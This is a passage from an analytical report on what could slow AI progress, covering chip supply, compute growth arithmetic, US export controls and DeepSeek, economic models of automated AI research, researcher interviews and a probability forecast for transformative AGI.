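Memory design also affects electricity use, because computers now spend more energy moving data than calculating with it, according to Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) in *AI+HW 2035*. They want designers to stack memory and processors in the same block or to calculate inside the memory itself. Genewein and colleagues warn that the time it takes to move data, within a chip and among thousands of chips, could become the main limit on larger systems. Faster processors would then add little, as Amdahl's law predicts.

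### Chip plants

Processor factories take the longest to build. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new plant takes two to three years. He said the $52 billion to $56 billion the company would invest that year would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Only one company makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

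AI companies can meanwhile take a larger share of the chips that existing plants make. AI processors brought TSMC less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so AI companies have room to outbid the makers of phones and ordinary computers. But they can make this gain only once. If AI's share of output rose from a fifth to four-fifths, the supply of AI chips would quadruple, and demand growing 2.5-fold a year would catch up in about eighteen months. After that, growth in supply would depend on new plants, and companies would already have had to start building most of them.

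### How much slower progress would be if one input stalled

The growth of effective compute allows a rough estimate of the effect these shortages could have. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms triple what the same amount of computing can achieve. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

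| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | about 180,000 times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | about 1,800 times |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | about 240 times |

The totals differ by a factor of several hundred, but the delays look modest by comparison. At the full rate, effective compute would grow 240-fold in a little over two years and 1,800-fold in about three. If spending growth and hardware improvement both stopped, two years of growth would take five. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on the forecast. The delay would ruin the plans of a company that had borrowed against the faster schedule, but it would hardly matter to someone asking whether a capability will exist by 2050.

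The two lower rows also somewhat understate the stock of chips, because a company whose budget stops growing still buys chips every year. If purchases had been growing 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5) and then stayed level, with no further improvement in hardware, the total installed computing power would still grow nearly fivefold in five years, provided the chips lasted that long.

Spending is the factor most likely to slow. If it grew 2.5-fold every year from $400 billion in 2025, it would reach $39 trillion in 2030, about a third of current annual world output. The 75% rise expected for 2026 is already below the trend. If spending kept growing at 75% a year and the other two factors stayed on trend, effective compute would grow about 7.9-fold a year and 30,000-fold over five years. Morales reports that the IEA's outlook includes $4 trillion of spending by 2030. Spread over five years, that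 averages $800 billion a year, not much more than the largest companies were likely to spend in 2026. The figures may not cover the same things, but they suggest a future closer to the second row than the first.

The full growth rate is also hard to reconcile with projected electricity use. The two growth factors other than algorithms would multiply the amount of computing by about 740 in five years, while the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. To do 740 times the computing with three times the electricity, engineers would have to triple the calculations done per unit of electricity every year. Chen and colleagues set a goal of making AI a thousand times more efficient in ten years, which is a doubling every year, and they count savings from better models as well as better hardware. The comparison is rough, because the IEA's category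 does not match the chips that Genewein and colleagues count.

Multiplying the three factors assumes that one can stop while the others carry on, which is doubtful:

- The spending factor is measured in dollars. When memory doubles in price, a company can spend more and get no more computing, so a shortage can cut the hardware factor while spending keeps rising.
- Sales of AI chips pay for the research that produces better ones. If spending stalled, hardware would probably improve more slowly a few years later.
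- Researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development takes most of the computing that AI companies pay for. Some past gains in efficiency also appeared only at large scale.

These links make the lower rows optimistic, and they probably matter more than the correction for the stock of chips if a shortage lasts many years. However, scarce computing also gives researchers a stronger reason to look for savings. The algorithm factor is the least certain of the three. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and over five years the high figure compounds to 243 times the low one. That gap is as large as the whole contribution Genewein and colleagues expect from algorithms.

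### Chip export controls and China

The shortages so far have affected every AI developer. China's developers have faced another since October 2022, when the United States began barring companies from selling them the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making such chips. Their position resembles that of the industries that lost their supply of cotton or rare earths.

The embargo has been leaky and has changed almost every year. Nvidia designed two weaker chips for China, the A800 and the H800, and the American government banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government banned and then allowed again in 2025. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the considerably stronger H200. Chinese companies have also rented computers abroad and obtained others from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute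 in Washington, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

DeepSeek provides the best-documented technical response to the shortage. Nvidia's H800 chips could calculate as fast as its H100s but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage this traffic, so the rest could keep calculating while data moved. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The final training run of the V3 model, in 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta had needed about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million is the cost of those chip-hours at a rental price of $2 each,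 and excludes staff and earlier experiments.

DeepSeek's work on data traffic was clearly a response to the H800's weakness. Its other savings are harder to attribute to the export controls, because American developers were pursuing similar methods without those limits on their chip purchases, and there is no unaffected group of Chinese companies to compare with. DeepSeek also published its methods, so rivals with more chips could use them too. If a technique doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a company with a fifth as many chips as a rival still has a fifth as much effective compute.

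Chinese manufacturers have made their own AI chips. SMIC, China's leading chip maker, produces Huawei's Ascend processors with older optical machines, printing the finest layers several times. Each chip is weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei connects more of them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips to get about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system with 72, but draws about four times as much electricity. China can tolerate the extra consumption because it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. American companies have the chips but are waiting for enough electricity to run them.

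Critics of the controls say the controls created this industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He had an interest in selling more chips, but his argument fits the theory of induced innovation, because a ban guarantees customers for a domestic supplier even while its product is worse. The Chinese government has since strengthened that guarantee by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when the US government allows it.

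Some of the evidence that the export controls still limit Chinese AI companies comes from the companies the controls were said to have spurred. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler was defending the controls, and estimates that include Huawei's stock of parts made by TSMC are higher, but even those put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

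Two missing inputs explain much of that gap. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, whose own manufacturers are years behind the three leaders. China has also never been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

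Shortages have delayed Chinese AI models by months. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Genewein and colleagues assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate a seven-month lag means having about a quarter as much of it. If shortages slowed growth to 4.5 times a year, the same deficit would put China nearly eleven months behind. The lag in months can therefore stay steady while the severity of the shortage changes.

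The lag may also understate how much the controls hurt. Catching up is easier than leading, and American companies accuse Chinese developers of training on the output of American models. A developer that trails by seven months may also have far fewer chips left to serve customers or run experiments. But some of the lag would exist without the controls, since American companies started ahead and had more money. Chinese engineers found ways to build strong models with fewer and weaker chips, but by late 2025 they still could not make as many good chips as they wanted.

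## Economic models and expert interviews on what could slow AI

People did the inventing in nearly all the cases so far, and a society can train only so many inventors. Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap depends on that limit. AI could loosen the limit, because a company whose AI can do a researcher's job can run more copies as soon as it has the computers. The chip industry took four decades to expand its research 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the company could reach the same increase after about fifteen months at no extra cost.

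If ingenuity became abundant, research would be limited by whatever else it needs, such as computers for experiments or judgement that AI still lacks. Several economists have tried to work out whether shortages of these inputs would stop progress or only slow it.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues begin with an ordinary model of innovation, in which researchers improve algorithms and each improvement affects how hard the next one is to find. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. If making algorithms 1% better increased yearly improvement by more than 1%, with the same researchers, progress would accelerate by itself. In established industries, this elasticity is well below one.

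AI adds a second path, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the flow of new improvements by 0.4%. It also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the flow by another 0.2%. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.8, and progress slows unless somebody adds people or chips. If each 1% of capability raised the flow by 0.4% instead, the total would be 1.2, and progress would speed up without more people or chips.

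The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In this model, the explosion might not happen, because the total can be one or less even when research is fully automated. The loop can also weaken as it runs if AI can't do some part of the research, data runs out, or companies lack computing power for experiments, for training, or for running the AI researchers.

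Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the loop is to the threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that algorithms and research effort both triple each year, so that in the long run 1% more effort yields 1% better algorithms. Judging from past models, 1% better algorithms add about 0.065 points to the index. Acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above a model that Anthropic had released in February 2025, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

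This result is sensitive to uncertain estimates. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues cite different estimates of that. If the rate is tenfold a year, an estimate for the whole process of building a model, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the reported gain. If it is 1.5-fold a year, an estimate for small models, the threshold rises above 40%. The effect of AI on research also seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI to write code had risen 100-fold in six months.

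### Whether computing for experiments would bind

Researchers can save computing by choosing experiments well or testing an idea on a small model first, but they may eventually have to try the idea at full size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing in AI research.

Whitfill and Wu used the same kind of production function as the theory of scarce inputs, with research computing and labour as the inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, a growing population of AI researchers might cause an explosion in AI progress with no new chips. If it is below one, computing limits how far research effort can grow. Progress could then explode only if each advance made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause the explosion,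 which they find implausible.

Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of one doubles its computing per employee, while a company with an elasticity of 2.58 uses six times as much.

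Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between thinking and computing when they treated raw computing as the input. When they instead assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, they got −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace such experiments at all.

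| Data used | Elasticity with raw computing | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Some estimates are above one and others below because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs a hundred times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the input is raw computing, that share grew as the price fell, as it would if computing replaced labour easily. If the input is large experiments, companies were spending more on something that had become more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

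Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs 10%. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticities would not change, but they would if the true ratio drifted. Fixing the ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, although the pessimistic version requires data on that number. The optimistic version uses raw computing as the input, but if that were right, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

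The elasticity of 0.89 in the table is below one, so computing would eventually limit progress, but with equal weights on the two inputs the ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting level. Even with an elasticity near zero, there might be a way around the limit. If AI became much better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones, the same computers could do the work of many more large experiments.

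Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, and how much with twice the computing. Until somebody does this, models that leave the question out need to be interpreted carefully. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when AI can replace human researchers but expressly excludes shortages of computing for experiments and training, so a favourable result would show only that people are not the bottleneck.

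### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti model AI's effect on an economy in which every task is necessary. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. If machines could supply unlimited labour for half of all paid human work, which makes up a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%.

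These numbers depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 the 18% gain becomes 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same production function would give a gain of about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts over time depend more on how fast machines improve. In one version, machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and, if machines can eventually do everything, income becomes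 infinite by about 2060, by which point the equations no longer describe a real economy. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

Both versions use the same elasticity, so a reader can accept weak links and still expect an explosion. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses the slower outlook, but notes that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly. Jones adds that weak links could delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward. One broken link can stop the whole chain, and somebody could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to break into a bank or a virology laboratory,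 even though that AI cannot run the economy.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow AI's progress from human-level ability to superintelligence, and what might counter each. They leave open how serious each one is. Much of the evidence concerns today's systems, so readers can tell which counters have worked somewhere and which are still only proposals.

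| Possible bottleneck | Proposed counter | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Synthetic data, simulation, learning by trial and error | Works where a program can check the answer |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Revenue from AI, better efficiency, new construction | Large efficiency gains, but continuing shortages |
| Neural networks of the present kind are not enough | More research, with help from AI | Additions such as step-by-step reasoning have worked, but continual learning is unsolved |
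| Research gets harder | AI that chooses better experiments and works cheaply | Real help, but no proof that it outpaces the rising difficulty |
| AI cannot form new concepts from raw observation | Large groups of AI agents, or learning by interaction | Proposal only |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman work | AI that writes tests and helps human judges | Proposal only, outside fields with automatic checking |
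| Governments or the public slow AI down | Commercial and military competition | Strong competition, but the outcome is undecided |

Efficiency has the best record. Genewein and colleagues report that since 2023 the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on one estimate and 13 on another, though price competition explains part of the decline. There is less support for the idea that AI will pay for its own growth. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still provide most of the money these companies spend.

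The evidence that AI can do research is stronger than it was a year ago. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is evidence about research judgement, which many people expected AI to lack for longer.

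If AI has to form new concepts by observing the world, the speed of physical experiments would limit how fast it progresses. Faster computers can help AI propose a new law of chemistry sooner, but they cannot speed up the reaction that tests it. Public opposition could also slow AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

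Most of the ways to counter these bottlenecks rely on more capable AI, more computing power, or both, so several are likely to succeed or fail together. Assigning each bottleneck an independent probability would therefore overstate the chance of a middling outcome.

### Interviews with AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 researchers who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations, so the sample leans towards people already interested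 in AI that improves AI.

Computing came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. The 14 interviewees who did not mention computing may still have thought it important. Of the 11 who did, some regarded it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. One author sorted the answers into themes, with no second reader to check them.

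Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two people clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

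Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff had watched progress from the inside, but they had also chosen to join firms that depend on investors' enthusiasm. Academics told the interviewers that academic culture rewards scepticism. In Wise's study, specialists' predictions about their own fields were no more accurate than outsiders' predictions, so closeness to the work is not enough to determine which group is right.

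AI has since reached some of the milestones the interviewees proposed. Several interviewees described progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. By April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview was beating human researchers given up to 40 hours on optimisation problems, though models still solved few complex debugging problems. The interviews are therefore a better guide to which limits researchers worry about than to when AI will reach them.

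### Ten requirements multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, contains one of the lowest published forecasts. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less and is already used on a large scale. The contest's judges had put the chance of something similar by 2043 at 10% to 45%.

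Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of each requirement on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met:

| Requirement by 2043 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay prompted by AI itself | 90% |
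| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. They anticipated the objection that any list of ten probabilities has a small product, and replied that they had defined each step broadly enough to cover many routes. They had also read Clarke on failed predictions, and did not rest their case on the failure of any single design. Their estimates, they said, already allowed for success at one step making the next easier. They had raised some estimates for this reason and lowered others because they thought advanced AI would make war and regulation more likely.

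Their arithmetic is valid, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer however closely the steps are linked. But it is hard to imagine the conditions fully. The steps for robots and factories are conditional on AI that learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour to run. Companies could use millions of copies of it to work on robots and chip plants, so estimates of 60% and 46% seem low, although factories would still take years to build.

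Some of the reasoning is also out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a human-level AI would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, so the cost had to fall 40,000-fold. They expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years, which is cautious but not absurd, since the long-run trend of 1.5-fold a year would give about 440-fold. Software made the larger difference. If prices kept falling about tenfold a year, as they have recently, a 40,000-fold reduction would take less than five years. At the 4-fold rate that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, it would take less than eight. These rates describe the cost of things AI can already do, and may not hold for abilities it still lacks.

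The low estimate for fast learning was based on how people learn, by doing one thing after another for decades. An AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human cook. Since that estimate, developers have trained models on huge numbers of mathematical and programming problems in parallel, which removes the delay for work that a program can check, but not for work that needs a kitchen, a patient or a customer.

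Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their doubts about algorithms with four tasks that AI had failed at for years: walking, simulating a worm's nervous system, driving and radiology. Robots have since become much better at walking and running, and a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025. In 2024, researchers in China published a simulated worm that moves in a zigzag like the real animal. Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. Their scepticism about radiology has held up better, as American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

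If these developments justify raising the estimates for algorithms, learning and cost to 90% each, which is generous, the product becomes 7.6%. Raising the estimates for robots and chips to 90% as well gives 22%, which is inside the judges' range. The forecast of 0.4% therefore looks much too low, but the original definition was so demanding that a careful person could still think the event unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected astonishing progress before 2043, but an AI that wrote well-cited scientific papers at great expense would not have met their definition.

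### Limits on adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main limit is how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. They distinguish this step from inventing a method and building useful products with it, and expect it to take decades however quickly the methods improve. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but by 1920 electric motors supplied only about half the power in American factories. Replacing a steam engine with one big motor had brought little benefit, and the large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

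Radiology fits this account. American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms by 2023, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote a developer who found that an algorithm might fail when moved to another hospital. The developer also found that radiologists spend much of their time talking to other doctors, and that medicine is organised to avoid new risks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

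Those expectations may be too low. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before they could use electricity well. An AI agent can often use the same software as the employee it assists, and it can write the code that connects it to a firm's older systems. But it cannot change a licensing law or accept legal responsibility for a mistake, so adoption is likely to be fastest in work where errors do little harm and are easy to notice.

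Slow adoption also holds back AI research less than it holds back the economy, because AI companies use their own products. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow abilities could accelerate for some time while other firms saw little change. AI companies would still need money for computers, and investors are unlikely to provide it indefinitely if customers are slow to buy.
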